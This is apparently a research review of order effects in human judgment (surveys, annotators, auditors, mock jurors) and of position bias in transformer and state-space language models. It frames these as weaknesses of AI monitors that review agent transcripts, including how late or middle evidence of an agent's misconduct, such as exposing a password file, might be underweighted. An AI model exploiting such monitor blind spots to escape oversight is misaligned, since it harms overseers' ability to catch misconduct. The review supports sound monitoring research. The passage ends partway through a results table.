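In 1947, Gallup asked whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. Support for union spending fell from 23.2 percent when that question came first to 16.3 percent when it came second, while support for business spending rose from 13.3 to 23.6 percent. In both cases, answers to the second question moved toward answers to the first. Stark and colleagues found smaller shifts in the same directions in the United States in 2014, and no significant shift in the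 four samples where people viewed unions and businesses similarly.

These respondents were not clearly mistaken, because the earlier question reminded them of a comparison they had overlooked. This resembles the updating effects that Horne and Livengood distinguish from true ordering effects. A monitor might likewise give a better answer about an agent's conduct after being asked what a human employee could do in the same position.

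The effect of question order often depends on how the respondent answered the earlier question. Smith found this in eight of the ten examples he examined. In one, interviewers asked about confidence in major companies before or after a set of statements about alienation, including one that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Among people who agreed with that statement, 22.6 percent had a great deal of confidence in companies when asked about it first, compared with 11.9 percent when asked after the statements. Among people who disagreed, the figure was 39 percent in both orders.

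The alienation statements affected answers about companies, the first of 13 institutions on the list, but had no significant effect on answers about the other 12. If AI overseers behave similarly, a grave transcript in a batch would mostly distort the verdict on the next transcript, and a researcher would have to look at pairs of adjacent transcripts to find the effect.

### People who label one item after another

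Annotators, who label examples for training AI models, make the same judgment over and over. Their work is closer to a monitor's than that of most survey respondents, who give opinions on a few dozen different questions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied 908 US annotators who each judged a batch of up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned 3,000 tweets to batches and randomized the order within each batch.

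Tweet order affected how annotators applied these labels. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet in a batch as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive language. Overall, they labeled about 30 percent of tweets as hate speech, so they were using that label almost a tenth less often by the end.

Beck and colleagues compared five layouts of the task, such as putting both questions on one screen or going through the whole batch once for each question. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label, and no combination showed a significant rise. The researchers suggest that the annotators grew tired or bored.

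The results across layouts only partly support fatigue as the explanation. When annotators judged all the tweets for offensive language and then all of them again for hate speech, hate speech labels fell by nearly 6 points over the batch. That fits fatigue, since the hate speech judgments came last. But when annotators reversed the two passes, neither label declined significantly, although the work was just as long.

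The main weakness of the study is that every annotator who received a batch saw its tweets in the same order. The researchers could therefore compare only different tweets at different positions, not the labels the same tweet received early and late. With 60 batches, there were only 60 tweets at each position, and the later ones may have been slightly milder by chance. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomization could have produced the decline.

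The fixed order also makes the results less certain than they appear. The published standard errors match the usual formula for 44,550 independent labels. But about 15 people labeled each tweet at the same position, and their labels tend to agree. If two labels for the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large (the square root of 1 + 14 × 0.3). The decline in offensive language labels would still be significant, but the decline in hate speech labels would not. Giving each annotator a separate random order would have avoided most of this problem.

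Annotators also respond to the order of the questions about each tweet. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected the tweet labels that Beck and colleagues analyzed. Their paper, *Annotation Sensitivity*, cites an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3 percent when it came after the question on offensive language. That gap is larger than the total decline over 50 tweets.

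Such differences can carry over into models. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. In two of the layouts, annotators answered both questions about a tweet before moving on to the next. Models detected hate speech with a balanced accuracy of 70.4 percent when trained on labels from the layout where the hate speech question came first, and 68.1 percent when it came second. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful tweets and the accuracy on the rest. The difference is small, and the test labels came from annotators subject to the same influences.

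An annotator's label can depend on the preceding item as well as on the current item's position in the batch. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three data sets that an annotator who had just given a label could be more or less likely to give it again. A poor item could also raise or lower the rating of the next one. A batch can therefore contain both assimilation and contrast, which averaging labels by position would not reveal.

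### How common the effects are

The famous examples give an exaggerated picture of order effects because researchers often picked questions they expected to interfere with each other. Smith looked for accidental effects in the 1988 General Social Survey, in which 358 questions appeared among different questions on different versions of the questionnaire. After adjusting for the survey's sampling design, he found that answers to 3.6 percent of them differed significantly between versions, which is below the 5 percent expected by chance. On closer inspection, he judged about six to be real order effects. Schuman and Presser had found about three among 113 questions in a Detroit survey.

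Smith estimated from this evidence that about one question in every 40 to 60 shows an unexpected effect. He considered the figure too low because the survey kept questions on the same topic together in a fixed order, and those questions are the most likely to affect one another. The items an AI overseer reviews are more like a block of same-topic questions than a mixed questionnaire, because they usually concern the same agent or the same kind of misconduct.

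Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, analyzed answers from 11,793 Facebook users to 53 questions asked in random order. They estimated that moving a question from the start of the survey to the end changed its average answer by at most about 0.3 standard deviations, and by less for most questions. The question immediately before also had some effect in about one in ten possible pairs, usually below 0.2 standard deviations, but these results changed depending on which half of the survey positions they analyzed.

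Zhang and colleagues then ran a 33-question version in which about 4,200 people received a random order. Groups of similar size received an order chosen by an algorithm or by a survey expert. Compared with the random order, the other two orders shifted average answers by at most about 0.3 standard deviations.

They call these effects small, which is true of the average over a whole survey but may not be true of a single question. If half the respondents answer yes to a yes-or-no question, 0.3 standard deviations is 15 percentage points, close to the largest shift in the list of children's qualities. The estimates of position effects also left out the roughly 70 percent of people who did not finish the survey, and those people may have been the most prone to tire.

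Order can also shift answers up or down without changing how groups compare. When Stark and colleagues compared countries by their support for abortion or for campaign spending, the results hardly depended on which question came first; the correlation between the two orders was at least 0.91 for every question. A company that compares two AI agents using the same monitor and the same questions may therefore rank them correctly even if its figures for both are too low, unless one agent tends to misbehave later in a session than the other.

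### Shifts without a correct answer

Split-ballot experiments show that order changes answers, but they usually can't show which answer is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, trace this limit to the difference between facts and opinions. A researcher can in principle check someone's reported hourly pay against the employer's records, but no record contains a person's true opinion on abortion, so the researcher can only check whether the two orders give consistent answers. When support is 61 percent in one order and 48 percent in the other, neither figure nor their average is the correct one.

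The annotation experiments have the same limit. Annotators may have labeled fewer tweets as hateful because they began to overlook hateful ones, or because they learned with practice not to label harmless ones. In a monitor, the first change would lower the detection rate and the second would reduce false alarms. Researchers can tell the two apart if they know the right answer in advance, for instance because they put the harmful action into the record themselves.

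## Experiments on people who judge evidence piece by piece

A reviewer has to combine many items into one judgment. Solomon Asch studied a simple version of that task in 1946. He read students a list of traits and asked them to describe the person who had them. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The students who heard the good traits first formed a better impression, which is a primacy effect. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites later studies with the same result.

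Asch thought the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, "critical" suggests good judgment in an intelligent person but spite in an envious one. Alternatively, the words may keep their meaning while listeners pay less attention as the list goes on. More careful listening would remove the order effect only if inattention caused it.

### The belief-adjustment model

Other experiments found recency instead. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to explain both results with one formula in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and revises it after each item:

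new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the item − reference point)

When people treat items as evidence for or against a claim, strength runs from −1 to +1 and the reference point is 0. The weight depends on the current belief:

- for negative evidence, weight = α × old belief
- for positive evidence, weight = β × (1 − old belief)

Here α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The more strongly people believe something, the more a negative item lowers their belief and the less a positive item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

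Suppose a reviewer with full sensitivity (α = β = 1) starts at 0.5 on whether an agent broke a rule, then reads one item for the claim and one equally strong item against it:

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6, then −0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| −0.6, then +0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The reviewer ends up favoring whichever conclusion the last item supports. The negative item counts for 6 decibans when it comes first and 9.3 when it comes second. Under Bayes' rule it would count for 6 either way, and the two items would cancel.

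With full sensitivity, a positive item closes a fixed share of the distance between the current belief and 1, and a negative item removes a fixed share of the current belief. Two positive items of strength 0.6 and 0.3 therefore leave 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent of the original distance in either order, so the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. For one positive and one negative item, the final beliefs from the two orders differ by the product of the items' strengths, whatever the reviewer's initial belief. The difference is 0.36 when both items have strength 0.6 and 0.01 when both have strength 0.1.

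People may also treat each item as an estimate of the answer and move their belief toward it. Strength then runs from 0 to 1, and the reference point is the current belief. For example, someone who starts at 0.5 might read two items that favor the claim, with strengths of 0.9 and then 0.6. Their belief rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.63. In the reverse order, it rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71.

### Predictions for different tasks

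The model's predictions depend on when people have to answer. In step-by-step judgment, they state a revised belief after each item. In end-of-sequence judgment, they give one answer after seeing everything. The model assumes that in this case people start from an anchor, often the first item, and adjust it once for the rest together.

For a mixture of positive and negative evidence, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted:

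| Series | Task | Step-by-step | End-of-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short | Complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Simple or complex | Primacy | Primacy |

They treated about a dozen items or fewer as a short series and 17 or more as a long one. For short, complex tasks, they predicted recency in both modes, because people who can't hold all the evidence in mind revise their belief as they read, even if nobody has asked them to.

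In a long series, people become less sensitive to new items, perhaps because they tire or because their belief already rests on a lot of evidence. This drop in sensitivity can turn the recency effect into a primacy effect, even though the formula stays the same. If the reviewer's sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.3 before the second item, the final belief is 0.66 when the positive item comes first and 0.34 when it comes second.

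This flexibility makes the model hard to refute. Researchers can explain recency in an end-of-sequence task by calling the task complex, or primacy by calling it simple. The prediction that step-by-step judgment produces recency in short series leaves less room for reinterpretation.

### Auditors and the limits of training

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments in which 251 experienced auditors judged realistic audit cases. The order of the evidence made no significant difference when it was all positive or all negative. With two mixed items, the auditors gave more weight to the later one (a recency effect) when they judged after each item, but order had no significant effect when they judged only at the end. With four mixed items, they showed recency in both cases.

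The change between two items and four fits the idea that people resort to revising their judgment after each item when there are too many to weigh together. If so, they reach that limit by four items, which is a small file for an auditor.

Some of the model's other predictions did less well. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, confirmed that recency grows as two conflicting items differ more in value. But when each participant judged several combinations, the difference between the items determined the size of the effect whether or not they conflicted. A strong and a weak item on the same side could therefore also produce recency, contrary to the model's prediction for evidence that all points one way. People who treat items as estimates, as in the example with 0.9 and 0.6, would behave like this.

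The 1993 experiments also included training to help people understand the task and assess the evidence, but the recency effect remained. Practice with examples doesn't reliably prevent order effects either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal, and still showed order effects despite feedback after each trial. However, the recency that Wang and colleagues observed in a tactical task disappeared with practice.

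### A theft from a company safe

Experiments with mock jurors are closer to an overseer's work, because the jurors give a verdict on somebody's conduct. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, used the case of an employee whose company accused him of stealing from its safe. Few people knew the access code, and an eyewitness placed him at the scene, but someone else saw him shortly afterwards somewhere hard to reach in that time. Participants saw each of the twelve pieces of information once and couldn't go back.

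In the first study, 221 people saw either the incriminating evidence first or a balanced mixture. About half also said midway which verdict they were leaning toward. Those who saw the incriminating evidence first, and so the exonerating evidence last, gave lower probabilities of guilt. They also convicted less often, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The second study added a group that saw the exonerating evidence first, for a total of 332 people. Among those who did not state a leaning, the average estimated probability of guilt was 54 percent when the incriminating evidence came first, 65 percent with the balanced order and 69 percent when the exonerating evidence came first. Stating a leaning did not significantly change the effect of order. The results for people who did state one show how far opinion moved in the second half:

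| Evidence in the first half | Leaned toward guilt midway | Final probability of guilt | Final guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 60.5% | 53.3% | 32.6% |
| Balanced | 26.7% | 59.5% | 45.0% |
| Exonerating | 11.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% |

Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias in their provisional view. However, the participants overcorrected. The group least inclined to convict at the halfway point became the most inclined at the end, whereas an accurate correction would have led all three groups to the same verdicts.

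Among people who saw the evidence in the same order, those who had leaned toward guilt gave final estimates about 24 percentage points higher than those who had leaned toward innocence. The researchers randomly assigned the order but not the leanings, so the difference could mean that the leanings limited how far people revised their estimates, or only that some people are more willing than others to believe an accusation.

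Unlike most survey questions, this case also had a benchmark, because the researchers calculated that the evidence put the probability of guilt above 99.9 percent. Every group's average estimate was far below that, whatever the order of the evidence.

### Eight judgments or two

Engel and colleagues asked everyone for a judgment only at the end, so their experiment didn't test what happens when people judge after each item. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared judging after each item with judging less often. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defense evidence in a criminal case based loosely on that of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of killing her two babies. One group gave a judgment after every piece. The other gave one after each side's evidence, so it too judged midway rather than only at the end.

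In the step-by-step group, the average final probability of guilt was 67 percent when the prosecution came last and 48 percent when the defense did. Verdicts shifted the same way. In the group that judged only twice, neither measure differed significantly by order. The result for that second group contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction that complex tasks produce recency whatever the response mode, although Qiao and Lagnado concede that their case may not have been complex enough.

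They then had 93 other people judge the first side piece by piece and the second side as a block. The average was 61 percent with the prosecution last and 55 percent with the defense last, which is not a significant difference. Qiao and Lagnado infer that recency depends on judging the *latest* evidence piece by piece. The evidence for this is weak, because the data are compatible with effects ranging from primacy of about 4 points to recency of about 15. A recency effect as large as the original 19 points is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

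Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. The researchers used these estimates and each person's previous belief to calculate what that person should have believed under Bayes' rule. Step-by-step judgments did not differ significantly from these predictions at any stage, yet the final beliefs still depended on the order of the evidence. Either participants judged an item's strength differently depending on what came before it, or errors too small to detect at each step added up.

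The end-of-sequence results conflict with the theft case, where people showed recency without judging each item. One likely reason is that Qiao and Lagnado's participants received each side's evidence as a set, while those in the theft case saw one item at a time and couldn't return to it. The theft experiments were also larger and better able to detect a moderate effect. In an older experiment by Kerstholt and Jackson, which Engel and colleagues describe, people who judged after each new piece of evidence always showed recency. Those who judged once, at the end, showed it only when they had also received background information.

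Whether a study finds an order effect can also depend on what it measures. In *Law and order effects* (2022), 407 law students rated a murder suspect as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, but the order did not affect their conviction rate. A shift in belief changes a verdict only if it moves someone across their threshold for conviction. A test that records only whether a monitor flags a transcript could miss order effects for the same reason.

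### Judges, prosecutors and defense attorneys

Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 laypeople in Poland. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and for three of the cases participants also gave a rating after the first half.

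Participants showed a clear recency effect, and its size did not differ significantly between the four groups, though the difference was fairly close to significant (p = 0.073). With only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could have missed a real difference, so it doesn't establish that judges are as susceptible as everyone else. Participants went through the booklets at home, where nobody could check that they read the halves in order, but the researchers found the same recency effect in a follow-up laboratory experiment.

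Rating the first half of the evidence strengthened recency, pushing the final rating further in the direction of the second half. After reading the exonerating evidence, people who had rated the incriminating evidence judged the suspect more innocent than people who had only read it. Wojciechowski and colleagues explain this with quantum probability theory, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not the physics. In this theory, answering a question changes the state of mind from which the next judgment starts. A simpler explanation, from the belief-adjustment model, is that stating a high probability of guilt makes the later evidence of innocence seem more of a contrast.

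The order of evidence can also affect what trained people do. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot air defense officers on the army's simulators. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and took different actions against them when they received the same information in a different order.

### When an early leaning changes later evidence

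In the belief-adjustment model, an item's weight can change but its meaning is fixed. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) tested something closer to Asch's idea that people interpret new information to fit the view they have already formed.

In one experiment, 118 undergraduates imagined spending a $150 gift on a handheld organizer and read six descriptions of it, one per page. Half the students read about its useful features first and its price of nearly $200 fifth, while the other half read the price first and the features fifth. The other four descriptions were neutral on average in a pretest. After each page, the students rated how appealing the information made the product and said whether they were leaning toward buying it.

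Students rated the neutral descriptions 6.06 out of 9 when the features came first and 4.86 when the price came first. They rated the price 4.06 when they read it first and 5.02, about the middle of the scale, when they read it fifth, after the features. Of those who began with the features, 48 percent chose to buy, compared with 22 percent of those who began with the price.

In a second experiment, 54 students assessed scholarship candidates. Students who liked the first fact about a candidate also rated the later facts more highly. This is weaker evidence, because a generous student would rate every fact highly even if the first had no influence on the later ratings. The organizer experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose at random which description came first.

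The belief-adjustment model predicts recency when people judge a short series step by step, but Bond and colleagues' students did this and showed strong primacy. One difference from the mock trials is that four of the five descriptions after the first were neutral, so a reader could take them either way. In the trials, the later evidence clearly pointed against the earlier evidence and was harder to reinterpret.

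Work with Patriot officers supports a similar explanation. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman reports that experienced operators show primacy when they can explain away the latest information and recency when they can't. A reviewer who already trusts an agent could dismiss a vague complaint near the end of a file, but not a log entry showing a password file in a public folder.

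Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Bond and colleagues also found distortion in a third experiment, where the information was a lottery's payoff and the chance of winning it, both given as numbers.

Distortion is also hard to correct because people don't notice they are doing it. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, writes that nobody has found a way to eliminate it. Paying people for accuracy does not seem to remove it either, according to research cited in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*. Distortion also violates an assumption of the usual Bayes' rule calculation, that readers assess new evidence independently of their current opinion. A reader who distorts evidence could therefore combine every item correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

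### Why the timing of the question matters

Someone who states a belief after each item compares that item with the belief they just stated. In the belief-adjustment model, this comparison causes recency. Someone who answers only at the end can compare the items with one another, and may notice that a late one undermines an early one. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who answer at the end build a story that links the events, as Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed for jurors. It should then matter little whether the prosecution or the defense goes first, as long as the events still fit together.

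A single question partway through has less predictable effects. It strengthened recency among the Polish participants and made no significant difference in the theft case. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites another experiment in which students acting as jurors gave tentative verdicts that influenced their final ones. Wojciechowski and colleagues also describe an experiment in which more frequent questions about guilt made people less likely to abandon their initial belief. The form of the question may partly explain these differences, since a non-binding choice between guilty and not guilty commits a person to a less precise position than a rating out of ten. Testing this would require varying the form and the number of questions together, which no experiment described here did.

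Developers make the same choice when they decide whether a monitor should score each segment of a transcript as it arrives or give one verdict on the whole. The human experiments give some reason to prefer a single verdict when the material is short enough to consider together. They are a poor guide to long transcripts because the mock trials used twelve items or fewer. For longer series, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy whether people judge after each item or only at the end.

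## Proofs and training experiments on why language models depend on order

Language models don't tire over a long series as people may, so fatigue can't explain their order effects. Researchers have looked for the cause in the architecture, the fixed design of the calculation, and in training, which sets the numbers that the calculation uses. Different training might remove an order effect that training causes, but developers can only work around one that the architecture makes unavoidable.

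### Attention, masking and position encoding

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a process called attention moves information between tokens:

1. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector.
2. It scores how well a token's query matches the key of every token it can draw on.
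3. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the token's own vector.

Engineers call the addition in step 4 a residual connection. It carries a token's own information through the layer alongside whatever attention brings in.

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy that token from the input. With the mask, the model's representation of step 4,900 in a log can reflect step 40, but not the reverse. The model starts generating its verdict from the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole record.

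The scores in step 2 depend on the tokens' content but not on how far apart the tokens are, so developers add information about distance with a position encoding. ALiBi, one such encoding, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, so distant tokens get less weight. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, which makes the score depend partly on distance.

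### How much attention each position receives

The effect of the mask is easiest to calculate if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token then gives all its attention to itself, the second gives half to each of the first two, and token *i* gives 1/*i* to each of the first *i*. In a sequence of *n* tokens, position *j* receives attention from every token from *j* onward:

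total for position j = 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n = H_n − H_(j−1)

Here H_k is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H_0 is 0. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, call this total, added up over all layers, a position's "positional privilege". The table gives it for one layer and eight tokens, along with each position's share of the information that reaches the last token:

| Position | Total attention received | Share after one layer | Share after two layers | Share after two layers with residual connections |
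|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 12.5% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 1.72 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 12.5% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 12.5% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 12.5% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 0.27 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 31.6% |

The first position receives about 22 times as much attention as the last, but this doesn't by itself bias the verdict. The last token gives all eight positions the same weight, so after one layer they contribute equally to the verdict. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that primacy appears only with a second layer. By then, each position's vector is already a mixture of its own token and those before it. The first token is part of all eight mixtures and the eighth is part of only one, so each token's share of the verdict becomes proportional to its total in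 the second column.

More layers strengthen this effect. Chowdhury shows that in a model with H layers and no residual connections, a token a fraction *x* of the way through a long prompt has influence (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!. Under this formula, the first tenth of the prompt has 10 percent of the influence with one layer, 33 percent with two and 80 percent with four.

Residual connections work against this by preserving the last token's own information. In the final column of the table, each layer weights a token's own vector and the attention average equally. Influence is high at both ends of the sequence and lowest just before the last token, a lopsided version of the U-shape that researchers call "lost in the middle".

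### What real networks add

Real models don't spread their attention evenly. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof that allows for this. In a network with a causal mask, bounded weights and no residual connections, influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. This happens because attention never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero, so some influence always comes from the first token.

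Position encodings have the opposite effect, favoring nearby tokens. They found that with ALiBi, the most influential token is roughly t / (e^m − 1) places back, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is how much the attention score falls with each token of distance. With 32 layers and *m* = 0.5, that is about 50 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, while a larger *m* shortens it. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker effect.

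Influence in trained models doesn't collapse onto the first token, and the MIT team named this mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, largely resolved it by including residual connections and measuring how strongly each layer mixes tokens. They compared predicted with measured influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection, using models of 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. The predicted influence was off by an average of 62 percent of the prompt's length without residual connections and 9 percent with them.

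Chowdhury found the U-shape even in untrained networks with random weights. In a small 24-layer model, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training and about 1,000 times after ordinary training, so training made the middle relatively weaker.

These studies measure how much a small change in a token affects a model's output or internal state, not whether the model finds and uses a fact at that position. A model may need only a weak signal from the middle of a log to notice a copied password file. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to accuracy for future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the bias can't be overcome.

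In Chowdhury's theory, the built-in recency effect applies only to the last token, which is usually the end of the question rather than the last piece of evidence. Training spread the effect over the final 10 to 15 percent of the prompt. Rotary encoding has no systematic effect in an untrained network, because random vectors are still random after they are rotated. In models that use rotary encoding, a preference for late evidence must therefore come largely from training.

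### Do the impossibility theorems hold?

*Bias by Necessity* goes further and argues that primacy and anchoring (the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) are mathematically unavoidable in these models. Its theorems assume that the model has a causal mask, that it pays at least some attention to earlier tokens, and that its output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

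The argument begins with a lemma that earlier positions always receive more total attention. This is true if attention is even, but the proof assumes that later tokens give any two earlier positions equal attention, which is often false. Suppose that in a sequence of three tokens, the first gives all its attention to itself. The second gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third gives 0.1 to the first, 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to itself. This example satisfies the lemma's stated assumptions, but the totals are 1.2, 1.7 and 0.1, so the second position receives the most attention.

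The main theorem states that for any such model, some input can be reordered in a way that changes the probability of some output. This is true but follows almost directly from the assumption that output depends on position. The mask alone does not guarantee that order matters. In the one-layer network with even attention, the last token gives every position the same weight, so without a position encoding, shuffling the earlier tokens would leave the output unchanged even with the mask in place.

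The theorem also applies to any useful monitor, since a monitor's verdict should depend on whether permission came before or after an act. Wu, Guo and Yiu's proof doesn't show that the output changes when exchangeable evidence is reordered, which it would have to do to prove a bias. It also doesn't establish the size or direction of the effect. The paper measures primacy bias as the absolute difference between a model's outputs for a sequence and its reverse, so a model that favored the last item would also count as having a primacy bias.

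The anchoring theorem has a similar gap. It shows that attention to an anchor changes the model's internal state, but later steps in the calculation could cancel that change or make no use of it. The paper also gives an order-of-magnitude estimate that, in a typical 32-layer model, the answer must carry at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor. A nat is a unit of information, and learning which of two equally likely values an anchor had provides only 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). The paper's tests used two anchors per question, one high and one low, so the estimated minimum is more than four times the possible maximum. A third theorem concerns what it takes to remove order effects by averaging over every order.

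The experiments in the paper are better evidence of primacy than its proofs. In tests of 12 models from around 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, an anchor was placed in one of eight sentences before a question. The anchor had less effect the later it came, and an exponential curve explained 89 percent of the variation. However, the exponential shape comes from a separate assumption about how attention fades with distance, not from the theorems.

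The paper also reports an experiment with 289 people, in which an anchor had more effect when it came before the background information than when it came after. The researchers had predicted a difference of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and report 0.52. But the averages and standard deviations they give imply about 0.79, well above that range. The participants showed primacy, but the result doesn't confirm that the theory can predict the size of the effect.

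### Training models on memory tasks

Training can produce order effects too, as Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, showed by training models from scratch on tasks from human memory research. They used two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Each model read lists of 64 random nouns and then had to recall some or all of them:

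| Task | What the model had to recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | The whole list, in any order | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the first nouns |
| Running span | The last 1 to 7 nouns, with the number chosen at random | Better recall of later nouns |
| Both together | The last few nouns, then the whole list | U-shaped accuracy in both GPT-2 models |

The recency effect matches what the running span task rewarded. The model always needed the last noun, needed the seventh from the end one time in seven, and never needed anything earlier. Salvatore and colleagues regard the effect as an adaptation to training rather than a flaw. Training on ordinary text could produce the same effect, because the next word often depends most on the last few sentences. The effect can still be a flaw when the model is used as a monitor.

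Primacy is harder to explain this way, since free recall rewarded every noun equally. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that primacy came from processing the list in one direction, so they gave the same task to two other kinds of model, a recurrent network and T5. The recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so each token can draw on those before and after it. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start anywhere in the list.

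This supports the explanation, but recurrent networks and T5 differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would train the same network with and without the mask. The MIT team came closer to this by training small networks to find a matching item among eight and report its label. In one experiment, the match in the training data was always the first or last item. Without a position encoding, the networks with a causal mask developed a clear bias toward the first position compared with those without one.

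The MIT experiments also show how training data can change the pattern. When the match was equally likely to be at any position in the training sequences, deeper networks favored early items more, and position encodings reduced this bias. When the match was always first or last, the networks with position encodings became more accurate at both ends than in the middle. No other training data in the experiments produced this U-shape. In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, lead author Xinyi Wu advised developers who know their data are biased to fine-tune the model (train it further) as well as adjust its design.

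Salvatore and colleagues also looked for what causes primacy. Many transformers develop an attention sink, in which the first token attracts much of the attention despite carrying little meaning. When the researchers disrupted the layers with strong sinks, free recall got worse, especially for the first item, but running span hardly changed. In the combined task, the recall curves of both GPT-2 models were no longer U-shaped. The intervention affected whole attention layers and reduced recall throughout the list, so it may have damaged more than the sinks.

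Llama, the newest of the three designs, still made almost no errors on the combined task, but it started its recall from both ends of the list. Its training had therefore affected how it retrieved the nouns without changing how many it found.

### Models without attention

If causal masking were the only source of position bias, state-space models should be free of it, because they don't use attention. Like recurrent networks, they read tokens in sequence and update a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every earlier token.

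Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models. Each prompt repeated one token several times, with random tokens after each repetition, and ended with that same token. All seven models tended to predict a token that had followed an earlier repetition. The researchers then measured which repetition had the most influence, averaging over thousands of random prompts so that only position could explain a difference.

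Both kinds of model showed position effects, and no pattern distinguished the two. Of the transformers, Mistral favored late repetitions, while Gemma favored the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were more. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favored early repetitions. Position bias can therefore occur without causal attention, which also doesn't guarantee primacy. However, the test used meaningless sequences and the probabilities were small, so it is weak evidence of how strongly these models would misjudge a real record.

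### Same architecture, different biases

Two transformers can also favor opposite ends of the same material. Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025), in *Position of Uncertainty*, gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B questions in five languages, each with one relevant passage among several irrelevant ones. These are the percentages of correct answers when the prompt didn't label the passages by relevance:

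| Language | Qwen, passage first | Qwen, passage last | Llama, passage first | Llama, passage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.0 |
| Russian | 93.4 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| German | 64.4 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 64.6 |
| Hindi | 61.9 | 64.3 | 72.9 | 64.4 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 65.6 |

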